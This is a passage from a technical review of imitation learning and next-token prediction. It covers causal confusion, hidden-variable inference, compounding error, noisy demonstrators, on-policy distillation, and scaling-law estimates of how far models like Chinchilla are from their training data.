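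Unlike the hidden bit, this failure shows up in the sequence-level KL. Suppose that in a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver brakes once, for 50 frames, in response to a pedestrian. A model that ignores pedestrians can start braking with probability 1/950 in any frame and, once braking, stop with probability 1/50. Its most likely action is correct in 998 of the 1,000 frames, and its KL averages only 0.013 nats per frame. Over the whole recording, the KL is 12.8 nats, almost all of it because the model can't predict when braking begins and ends. A model with a sequence-level KL of 0.01 nats could not ignore pedestrians in this way. Causal confusion can therefore produce a large error over the sequence even when the average per frame is small, and a better fit to the recordings would fix it. Ortega and colleagues also treat it as a separate problem from theirs.

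As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then run the network with different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward, or ask the demonstrator what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes were enough to find the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. Choosing by reward also helped in all three Atari games, but asking the demonstrator did not. The method needs inputs that separate causes from effects. When they mixed the MountainCar inputs with a random rotation, the reward after 20 questions to the demonstrator fell from −140 to −165.

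Later methods use other knowledge instead of these trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the previous action, which lets it work from recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) requires control over how each episode starts, but no reward and no further questions to the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked, which helps if they looked at what mattered.

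Fitting the recordings more closely cannot distinguish between two explanations that match every recording equally well. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot can find the cup by looking for the bowl without increasing its training loss. A robot that does this fails once someone moves the bowl, which is like giving a model a prompt that never occurred in training.

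### Facts that the history gradually reveals

When a hidden fact lasts for a whole episode and leaves traces in the observations, a learner that starts without it can infer it as the episode goes on. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies which training methods let the learner do so.

They used the five-armed bandit problem again, and varied how often the demonstrator erred and how often the feedback was wrong. The learners applied Bayes' rule exactly, to exclude errors from imperfect training. One learner conditioned on its own past pulls, as behaviour cloning does, and the other treated them as interventions, as on-policy training does. After 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 trials per setting, the second learner matched the demonstrator in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The first matched the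 demonstrator in some settings, but in others it repeated its first pull forever, which was right one time in five. A slight change in an error rate could switch it between these outcomes.

The hidden-bit game shows where such a sharp boundary comes from. Once the model has settled on a value, its own picks add an average of 0.8 · log 9 = 1.76 nats of apparent evidence for that value per round. If the value is wrong, the observations add only 0.2 · log 1.5 = 0.08 nats against it. The two amounts would be equal if the observations were as accurate as the demonstrator, at 90%. At 89% accuracy, the model can stay wrong forever, while at 91% it always recovers.

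A less accurate demonstrator is therefore safer to imitate in this respect. Swamy and colleagues also observed this and attribute it to overlap, since a demonstrator who makes more mistakes visits more of the histories that the learner will reach.

Swamy and colleagues compare the average reward per step in very long episodes. For on-policy training with demonstrator labels, the learner's average shortfall is at most the recoverability parameter μ times its eventual error on its own histories, so early mistakes don't affect the bound. For behaviour cloning, the bound adds up the errors from every step, including the first. Swamy and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be this large on some problems even if the error on the demonstrator's histories goes to zero.

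In the hidden-bit example, the demonstrator's picks in a recording soon reveal the bit. The model predicts the first few picks poorly, but after that it predicts as well as someone who knows the bit. In its own rollouts, the model makes those first few picks itself, and they can decide the whole episode.

The model can train on-policy without the demonstrator by comparing its own rollouts with the recordings. In long recordings, 90% of the picks agree with the majority of the observations, while in the model's rollouts only 51% do. A training method that reduces this difference will move the model away from repeating itself. The method needs access to the environment but not to the hidden bit.

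Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator could see. On the HalfCheetah robot, the learner could tell only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Behaviour cloning did poorly when the learner received only the current state, and worse when it also received the last five steps. DAgger did not show the same decline, and on its own rollouts it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with those steps than without them. These results come from four runs per method.

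The guarantees require that the observations eventually reveal the hidden fact and that early mistakes are recoverable. A long conversation may reveal a user's level of expertise, but not a fact that matters for a single decision and leaves no trace afterwards.

### When recordings are enough

A learner can sometimes imitate a demonstrator who knew something it cannot see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. For a single decision, it gives an exact condition for when a learner can match the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes without ever seeing the outcomes.

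Their example uses drone footage of a motorway, which shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail lights, which the drivers can see. In one version, the right action depends on the tail light and the driver always takes it, but without the light the driver's actions look like coin flips. A learner that can't see the light and matches the distribution of these actions perfectly is right half the time.

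The condition applies to the diagram with the arrows leading out of the action deleted. In that diagram, some set of variables, all available to the learner before it acts, must make the action and the outcome independent. The set therefore has to account for every link between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. If such a set exists, the learner succeeds by copying the demonstrator's action probabilities given that set. Zhang and colleagues call this condition the π-backdoor criterion and prove that it is sufficient and necessary.

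The tail light violates the criterion because it affects both the driver's action and whether that action is right. If it affected only the action, as a driver's taste in music might, copying would work even though the model can't see it. The first pick in the hidden-bit game fails for the same reason, because the bit both influences the pick and determines whether it is correct.

The criterion is necessary only when the diagram is all we know. If it fails, no single method works for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram, but imitation may still be possible for the actual probabilities in the data. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies the case where some links are known to disappear under particular circumstances.

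Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the criterion to sequences of decisions. They describe a driver who reacts to car horns but is recorded without a microphone. If cameras show all the surrounding cars that determine when a horn sounds, the learner does not need the sound. In their numerical example, where the side camera is missing, the driver succeeds 100% of the time and the learner succeeds 50% of the time whatever it does.

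For a sequence, the check starts at the last decision and works backwards. Each step uses a causal diagram in which the learner, not the demonstrator, makes all the later decisions. An early action passes if it meets the π-backdoor criterion in that diagram, or if the later decisions make it irrelevant to the outcome, for example because the learner will always correct a mistake in it.

An older condition for sequences does not account for this change of decision-maker. Kumor and colleagues show the consequence in an example with two hidden coin flips. The demonstrator's first action copies the first coin, and its second copies a signal that shows whether the coins differ. The outcome is good if the two actions together reveal the second coin, so the demonstrator always succeeds. The learner can copy the second action perfectly but has to guess the first, so it succeeds half the time. The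 older condition holds in this example, although the one from Kumor and colleagues does not.

All these results assume the diagram is known. An engineer can draw one for a car with a known set of sensors, but drawing one for text from the internet would require stating what millions of authors knew when they wrote.

### Instruments and proxies

If copying fails, a method that uses only recordings needs another source of information about the hidden variable. One such source is an instrument, a recorded variable that influences what the learner sees but is unrelated to the hidden disturbance.

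A gust of wind, for instance, may push a drone one metre off course and also add one unit to the pilot's next recorded command. The pilot's rule is to steer back by the full offset, which is the sum of the gust's push and the drone's earlier position. These two parts are independent and have equal variance. A linear model fitted to the recordings learns to correct only half of every offset, because the unit the gust adds to the command cancels the pilot's correction for the gust's push. The earlier position can serve as an instrument because it is independent of the gust. If the model uses only the part of the offset that the earlier position predicts, it recovers the full correction.

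This works if the earlier position affects the command only through the current offset, and if the gust was not already blowing when the drone was in that earlier position. A long-lasting disturbance requires an instrument from further back in time. In their comparison of methods, Bo and Ghassami (2026, *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*) list three that use instruments. The first, from another 2022 paper by Swamy and co-workers, allows the hidden variable to affect the action one step later. Zeng and co-workers (2025) allow a delay of several steps, and Shao and co-workers (2025) allow the hidden variable to affect the next state.

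Bo and Ghassami use proxies, which are noisy indicators of the hidden variable. For example, among patients with the same vital signs, a clinician escalates treatment for 90% of those with a hidden condition and 10% of those without it. The condition is present in 80% of the patients who were unstable an hour earlier and 40% of those who were stable. A blood test for the condition is correct 60% of the time.

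| | Unstable earlier | Stable earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment escalated | 74% | 42% |
| Positive blood test | 56% | 48% |

The record contains both rows but not the condition. Positive tests differ by 8 points and escalation differs by 32, a ratio of 4. Across all patients, 46% test positive, 10 points below the 56% in the table. The method therefore subtracts 4 · 10 = 40 points from 74% and estimates that the clinician would escalate for 34% of patients if these vital signs were unrelated to the condition. This is correct if 30% of all patients have the condition, since 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.34.

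The calculation assumes that the blood test depends only on the hidden condition, and that the earlier state affects treatment only through the condition and the current vital signs. It also assumes that these vital signs can occur with or without the condition, and that no other hidden variable links them to the treatment. The proxies must also be informative enough. With a blood test this weak, an error of one percentage point in the rate of positive tests across all patients changes the answer by four points.

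The resulting policy takes the most common action, which here is not to escalate. If the two groups in the table are equally large, behaviour cloning on the vital signs gives escalation a probability of 58%, so it escalates. Cloning imitates better as long as deployment resembles the training data, because 60% of patients with these vital signs have the condition. The causal estimate ignores the connection between vital signs and the condition by design. This helps only if the connection changes, for example at a hospital with different patients. The clinician also can't use the estimate to identify which patients have the condition.

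Bo and Ghassami tested the method on real vital signs from intensive care, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. Its imitation error stayed lower than behaviour cloning's when they changed the patient population or the measurement noise. The data contained no treatment decisions, so they generated the clinician's actions from a rule of their own. The experiment therefore tests the method when its assumptions about the clinician hold, but does not show how often real clinicians satisfy them.

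## Controlled experiments on compounding error

In a video game or a puzzle with one right answer, researchers can build the demonstrator, record it as often as they like, and count the learner's mistakes when it acts. They can also lengthen the task while keeping the demonstrator fixed. The theorems about horizon describe this situation, and nobody can reproduce it with internet text.

### Longer tasks with the same demonstrator

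Foster and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction that, with shared parameters and a fixed payoff range, the learner's loss in payoff does not grow with H. In each task, they recorded rollouts from a neural network that acted as the demonstrator, then trained a second network on them from random weights. Both networks had the same architecture, so the model class contained the demonstrator. They also rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator averaged at most one point per rollout at every length.

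Two of the tasks do not get harder as they get longer. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure has to keep walking to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player destroys enemies using nine actions. The episode length H ranged from 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of recordings, as H increased, the learner's loss in payoff stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell in BeamRider, where the older bound would have allowed a tenfold rise. The fall may come from the extra data, since a 500-step recording contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one.

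These results match the theorem's prediction, although its bound is too loose to explain them. The Walker2d network has roughly 6,000 weights. If each has 16 bits, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance drops below 2, the distance's maximum, only after about 66,000 recordings, and Foster and colleagues trained on hundreds. BeamRider is the cleaner test because in Walker2d the demonstrator always made the exact movement at the centre of its distribution, while the learner's log-loss was computed from a bell curve, which can only approximate a single exact movement.

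The results were less clear in two tasks where length changes the problem. In one, a car moves forward along a grid of lanes and earns a point if it avoids every obstacle and reaches the goal. The loss in payoff rose slightly with H. In the other, a language task, a small version of the GPT-2 transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets by writing H more symbols, and it earned a point if the result was valid. The loss in payoff rose clearly with H in this task.

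Foster and colleagues attribute this rise to the larger class that longer bracket strings require. Their evidence is that a measure of the size of the demonstrator's weights grew with H, much more for the brackets than for the car. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The bracket network had the same number of parameters at every length, so a bound based on counting parameter settings is the same each time. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that sharing parameters across positions is not enough to make performance independent of length.

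Another experiment tested how well the loss predicts behaviour during one Walker2d training run with 500 recordings of 500 steps. With log-loss, both the loss on held-out recordings and an estimate of the Hellinger distance predicted the reward well. With squared error, some versions of the model had nearly the same held-out loss but very different rewards, though the estimated Hellinger distance still distinguished them.

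### A steady loss with unstable rollouts

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) had already found a more dramatic mismatch between loss and reward. They trained a model on 1,000 Walker2d recordings of 1,000 steps each, with a loss that measures the distance between the model's action and the demonstrator's. The held-out loss fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts swung sharply, even between consecutive updates. When they moved the weights of a good checkpoint slightly in two directions, the loss changed smoothly while the reward jumped.

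Further experiments tested 278 changes to the training procedure across several tasks. New recordings at every update did not stop the swings, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger networks and standard regularisation did not stop them either. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them but slowed training. This points to noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of data. The weights keep jittering around a good solution, and the walker's movements amplify the jitter.

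Controllers with the same training loss can behave very differently when deployed. Suppose that under perfect imitation, any deviation from the demonstrator's path stays the same size. One slightly wrong controller makes deviations grow by 1% per step, and another makes them shrink by 1%. Both are equally far from the demonstrator's controller, so they have the same squared error on the recorded demonstrations. After 1,000 steps, the first has multiplied a deviation by about 21,000 and the second has almost removed it. Block and colleagues suggest that SGD repeatedly moves between these two kinds of controller.

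The amplification can provably be exponential. If δ bounds how strongly the learner's error responds to the state, the squared-error loss is at most of order H · δ², while the payoff can drop by an amount of order H · (exp(cHδ) − 1) for some constant c. If the payoff is bounded, the drop stops growing once it reaches the maximum possible.

The horizon-free theorem is compatible with all of this because it uses the distance between whole rollouts. Suppose the demonstrator's and learner's actions are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and their means differ by a tenth of that standard deviation. The KL is 0.005 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps it is 5 nats, which is too large for a useful guarantee. A plot of per-step squared error can look flat while the sequence-level KL changes by several nats.

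The most effective remedy was to average the weights. After each update, an exponential moving average changes as follows:

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current weights

With γ = 0.01, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Jitter in different directions cancels out, and training can keep a high learning rate. Averaging reduced the swings in every set-up that Block and colleagues tried and never lowered performance, although the swings were already mild on some tasks, such as a simulated humanoid.

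A smaller experiment used a 270-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With greedy decoding, one version of the model continued a story with a boy and his dog refusing to share a ball. After one more update they shared it, and a few updates later they were fighting over it again. Weight averaging stabilised training and produced the model with the lowest held-out loss. However, Block and colleagues measured how much the stories differed rather than their quality, and changing the story from sharing to fighting doesn't make it worse. Greedy decoding can also turn a tiny change in two nearly equal probabilities into a different story. The language result therefore shows sensitivity to small updates, but not the loss of quality seen when the walker fell.

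### A puzzle that training on correct prefixes does not solve

On Walker2d, training found a good solution but kept fluctuating around it. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a puzzle on which training never gets close to a good solution. They distinguish this failure from compounding error, where the model is assumed to have already learned to predict each next token well after a correct prefix.

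The puzzle is a graph with several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, followed by the central node and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The answer lists the nodes on the path from the centre to the goal. The only choice is at the first step, since every later node has just one connection leading outwards. A person could solve the puzzle by tracing the arm back from the goal.

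During training, the model receives the correct answer up to each token it has to predict. Given the first node of the arm, it can find each later node by looking up one connection, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the loss on the first node can still train it to trace the arm back from the goal. Partial progress towards that method does not improve the prediction, because one wrong look-up usually leads to the wrong first node. With ten candidate rules for each of five look-ups, only one of the 100,000 combinations is right.

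Bachmann and Nagarajan trained Mamba and transformers, including the pretrained GPT-2 large, on 200,000 puzzles. They varied the number and length of the arms, and tested each model on new puzzles of the same shape. The models fitted the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles with d arms their accuracy was about 1/d, the same as picking an arm at random.

To test for the shortcut, they gave the model a random first node and let it continue. It followed that arm to the end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.

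Two further experiments changed the training. In the first, the model had to write the answer backwards from the goal. This made every token a simple look-up, and even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle. In the second, called teacherless training, placeholder tokens replaced the correct prefix, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. It usually could not fit even the training puzzles, but it succeeded on some of the easier graphs. On one of these, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as would be expected if it traced the arm back from the goal.

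A later paper on the same puzzle, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), notes that teacherless training did not work consistently but counts it as further evidence that correct prefixes cause the failure. That is a fair reading of the graphs where it worked, but on the others the model still did not learn the puzzle after removing the prefixes had removed the shortcut, so the shortcut cannot be the only obstacle. The successes also show that a transformer can work out the first node internally. Success at writing the answer backwards does not show this, because the model can then use the intermediate steps it has already written.

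Each puzzle has one correct answer, so the data have zero entropy and the expected log-loss on new puzzles equals the sequence-level KL. If sampling gives the right answer with probability 1/d, that KL is at least log d, which is 0.69 nats for two arms and 2.3 nats for ten. The error therefore shows up in the held-out loss. Log-loss also ranks the solutions correctly, since a model that traces the arm back has an expected loss of zero.

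Training fails to find that model, and the theorem for well-specified classes does not rule this out. The networks reached almost the lowest possible loss on their training set, as the theorem requires, but by the earlier count a network with a billion parameters would need about 11 billion sequences for the bound to be informative. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited data would not help, because the shortcut would still fit the later nodes of every new puzzle. With unlimited data, the model could no longer memorise the first nodes, so its training loss would stay at log d or more, well above the minimum that the theorems assume training reaches.

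### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The last two failures both occurred with flawless demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who acts correctly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution. The learner has to match the demonstrator without the noise.

A learner with a KL of zero to the recordings would reproduce the mistakes too, so closeness to the data is no longer enough. Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the noise exactly. It can then add the same noise to every candidate, choose the noisy candidate with the lowest log-loss, and use that candidate without its noise. If the clean demonstrator and all the candidates are deterministic, the result satisfies, up to a constant,

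Hel²(clean demonstrator, learner) ≤ (1 + η) · (1 − η)^(−(H+2)) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The exponent contains only the length. (An informal version in the paper's introduction seems to put log|Π| in the exponent too, but in the full theorem it is a separate factor.) The number of recordings needed for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with H. The factor (1 − η)^(−(H+2)) is:

| Noise per step | H = 31 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
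|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 8 billion | 10⁹⁷ |

The growth becomes serious when η is well above 1/H. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

A small example shows how such growth can arise. Suppose two candidate demonstrators differ only at the last step, and any earlier mistake leads to a dead end. With η = 20% and H = 31, only about one recording in 800 reaches the last step. The clean demonstrator reaches it every time, so the learner must get that step right, but almost none of its data cover it.

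When the learner acts and asks the noisy demonstrator for a label at each step, it always reaches the last step once it has learned the first 30, and the label it receives there is right at least 80% of the time. The corresponding theorem uses D, the squared Hellinger distance between the noisy demonstrator's labels and the learner's own noisy predictions on the learner's rollouts. It shows that the distance to the clean demonstrator is at most about (1 + η)/(1 − η)² · D. At η = 20%, this factor is 1.9 at every length.

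The learner still has to make D small. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm, NAIL, that needs a number of rollouts proportional to H² in general. Another algorithm removes the dependence on H when the demonstrator is deterministic, even if the learner doesn't know the noise, provided that mistakes are not too frequent and do not concentrate on one token.

These results are compatible with the finding of Foster and colleagues that labels on the learner's own states bring no general advantage. In their setting, the recordings come from the demonstrator that the learner is trying to match, whereas the recordings here come from a demonstrator worse than the one the learner is trying to match.

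#### On-policy distillation

Language-model developers already use a method of this kind, called on-policy distillation. A small model (the student) writes a reply, and a large model (the teacher) supplies next-token probabilities, or a sampled token, at every prefix of that reply. Training then moves the student's predictions at those prefixes towards the teacher's.

The teacher's and student's next-token distributions can be compared using either direction of KL. Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, which amounts to log-loss on a token sampled from the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's tokens and penalises those that have low probability under the teacher. Standard on-policy distillation samples replies from the student. The practical version of NAIL instead generates them with greedy decoding, because the student will be decoded that way after training, and then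 compares the full distributions on those prefixes.

Sriraman and colleagues compared both directions of both methods with behaviour cloning on modular addition. The model received 31 digits from 0 to 6 and wrote the running sum modulo 7 after each one. The teacher was a network that did this almost perfectly. They set η to 0 or 0.2, and at 0.2 the teacher replaced one token in five with a random digit. After its first wrong sum, the teacher wrote only random digits.

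At η = 0, behaviour cloning learned fastest, consistent with the theorem for clean demonstrators. At η = 0.2, only about 0.3% of the recordings contained no mistake. Behaviour cloning and both versions of standard on-policy distillation failed even after three million recordings or rollouts, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

Much of this contrast depends on the rule that digits after a mistake are random. A person who got one sum wrong would normally add the next digits correctly, so the rest of the recording would still show how to add. Sriraman and colleagues describe their noise as a worst case. The rule also affects the online methods at η = 0, because the teacher answers with random digits once the student has made a mistake. This probably explains why the forward version of standard distillation stayed near chance even with a supposedly clean teacher.

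Milder noise had mixed effects. In further tests with 3 to 31 digits and noise rates up to 20%, behaviour cloning sometimes learned faster with a little noise. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the mistakes exposed the learner to states outside the usual path, as deliberately added noise does in robotics.

The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the student was the 270-million-parameter version, which solved 9.1% of the test problems before training. The teacher's sampling temperature controlled the noise. At temperature 1 the teacher solved 59.9% of the problems, and at temperature 4 it wrote nonsense and solved none.

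At temperature 1, every on-policy method clearly beat behaviour cloning. The forward versions reached about 40% and the reverse versions slightly less. The theorem for clean demonstrators doesn't predict this gap, but it assumes that the student can match the teacher, and a student about a quarter of the size probably can't. The teacher's output at temperature 1 is also not noise-free, since it gets 40% of the problems wrong.

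At temperature 4, behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation made the student useless. The paper's main text reports that only the reverse version of NAIL remained effective, but its appendix reports that both versions improved on the original 9.1%, so the evidence for the forward version is uncertain. A teacher that solves no problems can still improve the student because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities at a prefix without changing their order. The teacher still ranks the same token first, and that ranking contains useful information if the prefix is sensible. This noise differs from the theorem's fixed error rate, so the experiment supports the method more than the formula.

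### Errors that follow the model's own errors

The experimenters programmed the teacher in modular addition to write random digits after one mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models also get worse after their own mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and wrote the new total, with no intermediate reasoning. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, and the procedure never changed. They varied the number of turns and the model size, using Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

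All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models went longer without an error, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an early mistake forward could not by itself cause this decline.

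To find out why accuracy fell over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 because of the longer context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. The effect was no smaller in larger models, but models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes.

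This is direct evidence against a constant error rate, which LeCun's formula assumes. But self-conditioning does not explain why so few runs were free of mistakes, because a run's first mistake always follows a correct history. The share of mistake-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn after correct histories.

A model could show this effect even if it matched its training data exactly. Suppose half the worked sums in the data come from careful writers, who get 1% of lines wrong, and half from careless ones, who get 20% wrong. The first line is wrong 10.5% of the time. If it is wrong, there is a 95% chance that the writer is careless, so the next line is wrong 19% of the time. A model with a KL of zero would make the same predictions, and would treat its own error as evidence of a careless writer. This is the self-delusion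 that Ortega and colleagues described, with the writer's carefulness as the hidden variable. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar but less specific hypothesis, that predicting the most likely next token makes errors more likely after errors. Their experiment doesn't establish what causes the effect, and the models they tested had also gone through later training.

They also draw a more hopeful conclusion from LeCun's formula. Under its assumptions, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length at which half the runs succeed, from 69 steps to 139. Small gains on short tests can therefore mean large gains on long tasks. When they asked for many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The best model they tested in 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning, managed more than 2,100,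 and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

### What small tasks can and cannot test

When the demonstrator is known, researchers can tell whether a model's mistake comes from failing to match the data or from reproducing errors in it. A wrong answer on the graph puzzle means the model has not matched the data, while a model that has matched a noisy teacher can still produce wrong sums. For ordinary text, researchers cannot make this distinction because the entropy is unknown.

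The experiments conflict with the theorems mainly because most of the theorems describe the model with the lowest loss, and on Walker2d and the graph puzzle, SGD did not reliably find a model that behaved like it. Foster and colleagues allow for imperfect training. If the training loss is ε nats per sequence above its minimum, their bound on lost payoff rises by only about R · ε, whatever the sequence length. But ε is the total over the sequence, so an excess of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 steps, which is enough to make the bound useless.

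None of these experiments tests the order-H barrier for misspecified classes. Foster and colleagues gave the learner the demonstrator's architecture, and Sriraman and colleagues did not vary the length of the GSM-8K replies or know how good the best possible student was. A direct test would distil a large model into several students too small to match it, at several reply lengths, and check whether log-loss increasingly favours students with more wrong replies as replies get longer.

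A small task can show that a mechanism exists, but the size of the effect depends on the experimenters' choices. Under the random-digit rule, one mistake makes a whole recording unusable, whereas most of it would stay usable if the teacher kept adding correctly. How often real text resembles either case has to be measured on large models.

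## Measurements on large language models

Nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text, so nobody can subtract it from a large model's log-loss and read off the KL. Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data, provide an estimate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

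L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Both fractions shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of the text, which would make L − E the KL per token. The fraction with N is then the part due to misspecification, because even the best transformer of that size cannot match the data. The fraction with D combines estimation error with imperfect optimisation.

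### Chinchilla's distance from its data

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs. Chinchilla's excess loss depends on which parameters you put into the formula (all values are in nats per token):

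| | As printed in 2022 | Unrounded | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy E | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Excess from limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Excess from limited training | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total excess | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

If the excess loss is the same at every position, the KL over 1,000 tokens is between 160 and 250 nats. The cumulative KL passes 1 nat within the first seven tokens.

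The misspecification term is about 0.08 nats per token in all three versions. If the formula is right, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on unlimited data would still have a KL of about 80 nats over 1,000 tokens.

The versions differ mainly in the entropy and the training term. Some of the difference comes from rounding, since the 2022 paper gave β as 0.28 while its source files had 0.2849. The rest comes from the fitting, where Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, and their optimiser stopped before it reached the best fit. The refit avoids this mistake, but Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover the losses from the colours of points in a published figure, so those losses are accurate only to about 0.01.

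### Why the entropy term is uncertain

Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error for E of 0.03 nats per token, or 30 nats over 1,000 tokens. They calculate this error by assuming that the formula has the right shape. No model has reached the loss E, so the estimate depends on how the curve continues beyond the largest runs. A different curve could fit the same runs and level off at a different loss.

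Two papers give reasons to doubt the shape of the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the alternative cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds, and to more data by more than half. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but that when fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it predicted the others less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

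E could also be too high if the data contains text like the earlier example of a number followed by its prime factors, where no efficient model can get its loss down to the entropy. The fitted runs would make little progress on such text, so the formula would count the remaining loss as entropy. The true KL would then be larger than the table shows.

You can also get a lower limit on the KL without estimating the entropy, which cancels when you compare two models on the same text. The worse model's KL is at least the difference in loss. On web pages from The Pile, a public collection of text, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a loss of 0.667 bits per byte for Chinchilla and 0.691 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Over a page of 4,000 bytes, very roughly 1,000 tokens, Gopher's KL was therefore at least 67 nats. (This assumes that Chinchilla had not already seen more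 of the test pages in training.)

Under either estimate, the bound on events that the data never contain is too weak to be useful. It guarantees only that an output stays within the data's support with probability at least 10⁻⁶⁸ at 157 nats, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁷ at 247 nats.

A larger model would not soon change this. According to the refit, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training tokens would have a KL of about 69 nats over 1,000 tokens. Reducing the KL to 1 nat would take about two million times Chinchilla's parameters and a million times its tokens. The formula is unreliable over such a range, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the bound to be useful for texts of this length.

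### Useful text at a large KL

Models with a KL of this size still write useful text. The bound describes the worst behaviour that such a KL permits, but much of a real model's excess may come from differences that don't matter to readers. If every token were a choice like the earlier one between "big" and "large", a model that picked one of the two words 76% of the time would have an excess of about 0.16 nats per token, as large as Chinchilla's in the refit.

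Some of the excess does matter, though. The refit gives Gopher an excess of 0.182 nats per token, only 0.026 more than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects from law to physics. If such a small difference in loss can accompany a clear difference in knowledge, Chinchilla's remaining excess of about 0.16 nats could reflect many more gaps in knowledge.

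The total is even less informative about rare behaviour, such as the admissions of ignorance discussed earlier. If their frequency drops from one text in a thousand to one in a million, the KL rises by only 0.006 nats, which is too little to detect when the entropy alone is uncertain by 30 nats.

### Drift in generated text

One can also check a model against its data without knowing the entropy of text, by comparing the model's log-loss on human text with its own entropy, which is its average log-loss on text it has generated. If the model matches the data, the two are equal at every position.

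Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the entropy of generated text was far above the log-loss on human text in the models of the time. GPT-2 had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations, a rise of 0.95 nats per token. The entropy started close to the log-loss and climbed as the text went on. The other three models they tested showed the same effect to a lesser degree. In the mildest case, perplexity rose from 28.1 to 34.7.

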